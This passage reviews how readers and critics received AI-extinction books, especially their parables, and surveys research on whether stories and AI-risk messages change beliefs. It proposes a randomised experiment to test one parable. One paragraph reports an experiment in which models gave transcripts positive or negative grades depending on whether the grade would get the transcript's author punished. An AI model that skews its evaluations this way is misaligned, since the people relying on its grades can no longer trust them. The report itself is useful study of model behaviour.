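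Blurbs are even weaker evidence, because authors do not print blurbs from people who disliked the book. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, quote the writer Tim Urban, who praises their "parables and crystal-clear explainers".

### People who already worried about AI

Buck Shlegeris liked the writing throughout. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he adds that the audiobook's narrator does "a hilarious job" of the dialogues and parables. He suggests that his reaction is unsurprising because he is a great fan of Yudkowsky's fiction. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, found the parables much easier to follow than some of Yudkowsky's earlier dialogues. He also thought that the chapters opened well and led naturally into one another. Adler's comparison with the older work shows that Yudkowsky has improved, but it doesn't show that newcomers would find the parables easy to follow.

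Shakeel Hashim had the opposite reaction to the prose. In his review for Transformer, a publication about AI policy, he wrote that the parables often convey their point but are "needlessly self-referential". One opens with the assurance that nothing like this ever happened, "it being just a parable". He found the writing smug and thought that flourishes from fantasy novels do not project competence, a serious fault in a book that asks governments to threaten to bomb data centres. He acknowledged that general readers might like what grates on him. One of his own readers found the book quite readable, but acknowledged being a longtime reader of Yudkowsky's essays.

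Collier thought the book was full of examples that don't quite make sense, and said she couldn't guess whether newcomers would find it convincing. Most of the others did make a prediction. The AI researcher Nina Panickssery, commenting on Shlegeris's review, predicted that the book would improve the average layperson's understanding, but Hashim thought its flaws would keep it from being an effective warning. Neither offered evidence from the public.

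Darren McKee disliked most of the parables and proposed a different kind of story. He said the parables got many chapters off to a rough start, and he thought their characters' odd way of speaking made the stories less effective. He much preferred the book's true story about leaded petrol. For his own introduction to AI risk, *Uncontrollable* (2023), he had looked for activities that almost every reader knows. He used listening to music and baking cookies to illustrate the power of intelligence, ordering a pizza and cleaning a room for the alignment problem, a smartphone for the problem of control, and food poisoning for the idea of risk.

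McKee's everyday examples have the advantage that anyone can judge whether a pizza order could go wrong as described, whereas only Yudkowsky and Soares know what their alien birds would do. But everyday mistakes are mostly small and easy to fix. A customer can send back the wrong pizza, while Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will get a second chance with a superintelligence. Everyday examples therefore fit their claim that an AI could go wrong much better than their claim that the mistake couldn't be corrected.

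The two books compete for the same readers, and McKee considers his own, *Uncontrollable*, the better introduction. He concedes that it is an empirical question whether people without a science background would struggle with the parables. William Kiely, who had read both books, leaned towards McKee's. Shlegeris wrote that he knew of nothing for laypeople half as good as the 2025 book, but when McKee asked, he said he had not read *Uncontrollable*.

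Miller answered the parables with a parody. In it, an adventurer finds a brass vessel in a ruin, and an old sage warns her that the djinn inside would grant her wishes and then destroy every living soul. She asks why a djinn must want anything of its own, since a key opens a lock without wanting to. The sage repeats that everyone dies, and adds that this would be "super inconvenient". Miller is mocking the book's jokey tone and its third chapter, which he says takes only about 2,500 words to argue that a capable AI will have wants. His parody makes the gap in that argument easy to see, but he wrote the sage's feeble answers himself, just as Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their scoffers' lines.

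When he republished the review in 2026, Miller reported that an experiment by Anthropic had begun to change his mind about the wants. Models had to grade a set of transcripts. When a negative grade would supposedly get a transcript's author punished, they gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade would supposedly do so, they gave the same transcripts positive grades 3% of the time. Miller concluded that the models steer by the consequences they expect, which is a step towards a goal but not yet one. The experiment moved him more than the parables had, and his opinion of the prose had not changed.

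### Newcomers

The two "semi-outsider" reviews are the most detailed accounts by people who came to the book without firm views. But both appeared on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, and both writers already knew something about its ideas.

The first reviewer, dvd, found the book pleasant to read and the analogies fun, but could not tell how literally to take them. Reading the passage about sweeteners, dvd reasoned that people in rich countries now eat too much sugar, which harms their health and fertility, so a sweetener without calories brings them closer to what evolution "wanted", which was reproduction. The reviewer realised that this was the wrong lesson and complained that "the trouble with analogies is that they don't tell me where to stop". The reviewer found the parables about birds and stones worse, and often distracting.

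Two other things, neither of which needs a story, did move dvd towards worrying. One was the argument that nobody knows how close the threshold of superintelligence is. The other was that Yudkowsky and Soares want something that would cost technology companies a great deal of money. Until then, dvd had suspected that AI executives talked about extinction to advertise their products. In the comments, dvd declined to put a number on extinction but accepted at least a 10% chance that most people would die or suffer severely, and would instantly press a pause button that had no side effects.

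This reviewer also wanted more facts. In dvd's view, the book "really shines" when it discusses oddities such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of text that made some language models behave bizarrely. Yudkowsky and Soares know many of the important people in the industry and could have told true stories about them. An anecdote may prove no more than an analogy, but the reader at least learns something else from it. McKee's liking for the leaded petrol story suggests a similar preference for facts.

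The second reviewer, a Spaniard of about forty, defended the parables, saying that they give readers an intuition and a concrete picture of what each chapter will explain, and that critics who dislike them have mistaken the intended audience. But the reviewer also listed the book's reliance on "parables, analogy and intuition" among the reasons to doubt it. After reading the book, the reviewer was more concerned but not persuaded, and put the risk at about one in five. For this reader, the parables apparently helped with understanding but somewhat reduced trust in the book.

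Doctors also reviewed the book. Huntington (2026), in Family Medicine, mentioned its storytelling and fables without complaint and found the tone cautious and "not shrill". Lawson (2025), in the British Journal of General Practice, wrote that the message seemed so melodramatic that he almost blushed to repeat it.

Ordinary readers rated the book fairly generously. By March 2026, it had 5,301 ratings on Goodreads, averaging 3.97 out of 5, and 73% of them were four or five stars. An earlier copy of the page, from around December 2025, shows 3,169 ratings and an average of 4.03. The small decline may mean that the keenest readers rated it first. But people choose which books to read and rate, and each rating covers the parables, the argument and the proposed treaty together.

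The written comments are more informative. The economist Jason Furman liked the "parables and fairy tales" and expected several to stick with him, but was "not at all convinced". He doubted that one AI could move so far ahead of all the others within months. A reader named Faith said much of the book was over her head, but she definitely understood the hypothetical scenarios. Another reader called the parables good and clear but worried about relying too much on the authors' narration with only a superficial understanding of the technology.

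Others thought the parables depended on knowing the answer already. One sympathetic reviewer expected the story of the aliens and their nests to confuse people unless they could see where it was going. A fan joked about knowing something was wrong on seeing 91 pebbles, which supports this view because the number comes from the Pebblesorters' history and means nothing to a newcomer. A man who had worked in AI for over three decades said he found the book hard to finish because its arguments rest entirely on fiction. He feared it would make people who work on AI safety look like "unscientific eccentrics".

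Two readers who drew comparisons with nuclear war reacted differently. Morgan Blackledge ranked the book with Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* among the most frightening he had read, and gave it five stars. Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, enjoyed it but found AI doom less visceral than nuclear war. Nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities, so an author writing about them has much less to invent.

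### Influence and reach

Yudkowsky has influenced some powerful people, though not always as he would wish. According to The Spectator, Sam Altman called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, and Transformer reports that Greg Brockman, another of the company's founders, was an avid reader of his work. This shows that people can take an author's ideas about superintelligence very seriously and still try to build it. But these accounts cover many years of essays, and neither man credits a particular parable.

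The 2025 book made The New York Times's bestseller lists for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction, and The New Yorker named it one of the best books of the year. AI in Context's video brought the Sable story to people who may never read the book. Bestseller lists rank short-term sales and do not measure how many buyers finished the book or what they believed afterwards.

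Shlegeris later said in an online discussion that the book had not had much effect on public perception of AI risk compared with *AI 2027*, and that various conversations had made him somewhat more negative about the book. An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed that *AI 2027* had made the greater visible impact so far, but expected the book to have more impact later, citing continuing sales and its use in university courses. Both were giving their impressions, and even a measured difference in impact would not show that *AI 2027* told the better story, because it was also free to read online and came out five months earlier.

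## Do experiments show that stories like these change minds?

Reviews and sales of a book about extinction by AI can't show whether its stories changed anyone's beliefs, because people who choose to read it already differ from people who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they decide at random who reads what. Psychologists have run many such experiments on stories, mostly about health and prejudice, and a few researchers have tested messages about AI risk.

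### Getting lost in a story

Much of this work builds on *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), which defined narrative transportation as a state in which a reader's attention, mental images and feelings all focus on the events of a story. Green and Brock suggested that absorbed readers argue back less, experience the events almost as if they had lived through them, and care about characters whose views may then influence their own. They measured absorption by asking readers to rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it".

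In Green and Brock's first three experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The more absorbed readers tended to think such violence was more common. They also favoured tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though this difference was less reliable. The story only implied these conclusions. In one experiment, the students also circled "Pinocchios", anything in the text that seemed false to them. The less absorbed half circled between ten and eleven on average, and the more absorbed half about four.

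These results don't show whether absorption changed the readers' beliefs or was only correlated with them. The fourth experiment tested this with a fable-like story about a boy and his dog who are starving on an iceberg and refuse to kill each other. Some students read it normally. Others had to look for words that a nine-year-old would find difficult, which made them less absorbed. On a seven-point scale of agreement with the story's values, such as loyalty to friends, the students who read normally averaged 4.86 and those who looked for difficult words averaged 4.65. Students who read an unrelated story or none at all averaged 4.50.

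The two groups who read the story had a combined average of 4.75, a quarter of a point above the students who did not read it. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread), a moderate effect. But the students answered immediately after reading, and it is much harder to persuade someone that a machine could kill everyone than to persuade them to value loyalty, which most people already approve of.

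Green and Brock also found that presenting a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference. In one experiment, students who thought they were reading a doctor's dream responded much like those who thought they were reading a newspaper report. Yudkowsky and Soares label the Sable story as an illustration, but this result suggests that the label may not stop readers from treating the story's events as evidence. The Pinocchio task also suggests that the readers who enjoy Sable most may be the least likely to notice an implausible step.

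The theory fits some of the AI stories better than others. The Sable story and Tegmark's Omega Team story are long enough for readers to become absorbed in them. Bostrom's sparrow fable is only a page long, and some readers of the parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* found them distracting, which is nearly the opposite of transportation. Telling readers that a story is just a parable also reminds them to keep their distance from it.

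### Is a story better than an argument?

A story can be more persuasive than no message at all but no more persuasive than a plain argument. The comparison with an argument matters more to a writer deciding how to open a chapter, because a parable takes up pages that could have been used for more argument.

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined the results of many experiments. It found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it, based on 7,376 people. Squaring 0.17 gives about 0.03, so exposure to the story accounted for roughly 3% of the variation in beliefs. The abstract also reports mixed results on whether fiction and non-fiction differ in how persuasive they are.

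*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons involving 24,380 people who watched or listened to films, television and radio. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, a story shifted people's responses by 0.24 standard deviations on average. With a shift of that size, about 59% of the people who saw the story would score above the median of the comparison group. The effect on beliefs alone was 0.32 standard deviations.

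The average effect was 0.32 in laboratory experiments but only 0.11 in field experiments, and the field estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The difference matters because people reading at home can skip a parable or put the book down.

The effects seem to last for a while. Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.27 when researchers measured responses immediately and 0.20 when they waited, in most cases for weeks or months. These averages come from different experiments, but when researchers tested people both soon after a story and much later, they nearly always found that its effect had faded.

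The advantage over a plain message is smaller or less certain. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 direct comparisons. Their average favoured stories by 0.23 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so they could not tell whether stories were really better. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that tested people both immediately and later. The later tests came between one day and six months afterwards, and two months on average. The table shows the advantage of stories over non-narrative messages, in standard deviations:

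| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes together | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

An advantage of 0.14 is small. If half of the people who read a plain message scored above a certain point, about 56% of those who read the story would. The advantage was still there two months later, but the effects of both messages could have faded by the same amount.

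The last row is discouraging for the AI books, which are mainly meant to make readers believe something unfamiliar. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, a meta-analysis of health messages, suggests why stories might do less to change beliefs. It associates beliefs and attitudes with thinking, which suits statistics, and intentions with feeling, which suits stories. Oschatz and Marker, however, found that stories had an advantage in changing attitudes, so the two analyses agree more about beliefs than about attitudes.

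The evidence on printed stories conflicts. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* covered 25 studies and found a significant effect for stories in audio and video but not for printed ones. Oschatz and Marker found an immediate advantage of 0.23 for printed stories, though from only six studies, and Rahmani and colleagues left print out. The figures for film and radio therefore can't be applied to a printed parable.

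A story's effect may also depend on its subject. Nearly all of the studies that Oschatz and Marker combined were about health, where a story might show a patient getting a cancer test that the audience could also get. The sparrow fable gives readers no such obvious next step. Environmental messages are a closer match to AI risk, because they are also meant to make people worry about something large and partly in the future. In *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that stories raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act. The effect on perceived risk was stronger in video, which is mildly encouraging for AI in Context's film about Sable.

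Stories may help most by attracting an audience. In several of the experiments that Rahmani and colleagues reviewed, people enjoyed the story more than the equivalent plain message. But none of the experiments that compared stories with plain messages let people choose what to watch or whether to watch. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make AI "a very easy thing to talk about". The same expert doubted that the easiest risks to talk about are necessarily the greatest.

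### Experiments with messages about AI

The largest experiments on AI risk used headlines. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would sound alike.

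In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, the rise was 0.25 points on the same scale. That experiment also used a ten-point scale, where the rise of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after a correction for the large number of tests. A few headlines without a plot or characters can therefore shift opinion a little, at least for a few minutes.

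Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation, and found no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference just short of significance after correction. In the third, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. In all conditions, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

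The closest thing to a test of any of the four books is a survey at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for 35, and the audience then asked questions. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people beforehand and afterwards how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming companies could continue largely unimpeded.

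Eighty-nine people answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, since the survey offered seven broad ranges. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

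This is weak evidence about the book and almost none about its parables. The event had no comparison group, and people who had just listened to Soares may have felt they ought to sound more worried. The audience had chosen to come and was already far more pessimistic than most AI researchers. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk. Still, the difference between newcomers and experts fits some reviewers' guess that the book would be more persuasive to people who had not heard the arguments before.

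Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They showed 1,063 Americans four short messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. One message about mental health used a very short first-person story in which an AI therapist left the speaker unsure what was real. It did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme.

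One sentence is not a fair test of storytelling. The ranking does not show that messages about extinction fail to change beliefs, since someone may accept that AI could kill everyone and still find a message about their own job more compelling. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may put readers off because people avoid thinking about death, but they did not test the title. They favour campaigning on everyday harms, so a test by someone without a preferred strategy would be useful.

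Fear may help if people trust the message. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, which summarizes an Oxford master's dissertation, describes a study in which 1,200 Americans received messages with different emotional appeals. Fear and the message's credibility were the main factors in raising their sense of risk. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for building support for it. A parable could increase fear while reducing credibility. This may have happened to the reader who became more concerned but listed the parables among the reasons to doubt the book.

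Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, tested articles and videos on American and Dutch participants. A commenter on *Paper Summary*, a forum post about the research, warned that people recruited through the survey site Prolific are unusually liberal and educated. Hoes and Gilardi used the same site but balanced their samples by ideology and gender.

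None of these experiments tested the sparrow fable, the Omega story, Russell's comparisons, or Yudkowsky and Soares's parables and scenario. The evidence that these particular stories change minds is therefore all testimony, and the experiments give only a rough idea of their likely effect.

### Public concern and its many causes

Our World in Data compared five surveys of Americans and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one (*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026).

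It is harder to tell how much the fear of extinction has grown. Someone who says yes when a pollster mentions the danger may never have thought of it before. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this problem by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, then counting how many people mention AI, robots or computers. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports a survey of 300 people, so its margin of error was about five percentage points either way. A later Observatory survey put the figure at 34%. But Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed polls in late 2025 and found that concern about losing control of AI had stayed at around 60%.

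Even a clear rise in the share of Americans worried about AI would not show that the books caused it. The United States has roughly 270 million adults. If a million of them read a book and all became worried as a result, the national share would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. A book can also reach people indirectly, through journalists, politicians or a video, but a poll can't separate this influence from the effect of other news.

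There was plenty of other AI news. AI systems became much more capable, more people used them, and company leaders warned about their own products. OpenAI twice announced pauses in its training after safety problems in 2026. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite found that 71% of Americans feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently. News reports had also linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until those reports spread in late August 2025, shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book.

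It is even harder to credit the earlier books with changing public opinion. Bostrom's and Tegmark's came out years before ChatGPT, and any effect they had probably came through researchers and company founders who read them, which would hardly show up in polls of the general public.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could test a parable by randomly assigning readers to four groups. The parable of two aliens watching human evolution would be a good choice because its claim, that a mind may not want what its training selected for, is easy to state without the story.

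| | Without the parable | With the parable |
|---|---|---|
| Without the argument | An unrelated text | The parable alone |
| With the argument | The argument alone | The argument and the parable |

Comparing the two groups who read the argument would show what the parable adds to it. Comparing the group who read only the parable with the group who read the unrelated text would show whether the story persuades people who never see the reasoning. All four texts should take about the same time to read. The group who read only the argument would get a fuller explanation in place of the parable, because an author could have written that instead.

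Researchers should give the main test about a month later and ask no questions about AI beforehand, since those might reveal the purpose. To measure belief, they could ask whether an AI trained to be helpful might end up with other goals. To measure understanding, they could describe a new case and ask what the argument implies about it. The reader who drew the wrong lesson from the passage on sweeteners might have failed this test. To measure recall, they could ask readers to write down the argument in their own words. Many might remember the aliens but forget why they were in the story, as seems to have happened with Bostrom's paperclips.

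Suppose 40% of those who read the argument alone accept its conclusion a month later, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 45% among those who also read the parable. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real rise of this size. The usual formula for the number of readers in each group gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

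The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the answers vary within each group, and 0.05 is the rise itself. Because the formula squares the rise, small effects need very large samples:

| Rise to detect | Readers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| From 40% to 50% | 385 |
| From 40% to 45% | 1,530 |
| From 40% to 42% | 9,500 |

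Five points is a reasonable target because it is about 0.13 standard deviations, close to the overall advantage Oschatz and Marker found for stories. If the parable's advantage were only the 0.02 they found for beliefs immediately after reading, the study would need more than 60,000 readers in each group, though an effect that small would hardly matter to an author.

Four groups of 1,530 make 6,120 readers. If 30% of recruits didn't return after a month, the researchers would have to recruit about 8,750 to end with that many, fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited across their three experiments. Testing whether the parable works better beside the argument than alone would take about twice as many readers, because the researchers would be comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error.

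Another group could read a parable that argues for the opposite conclusion, such as Miller's parody about the djinn, or one whose comparison plainly fails. If the bad parable changed as many minds as the good one, its readers would have been responding to the storytelling rather than the strength of the comparison.
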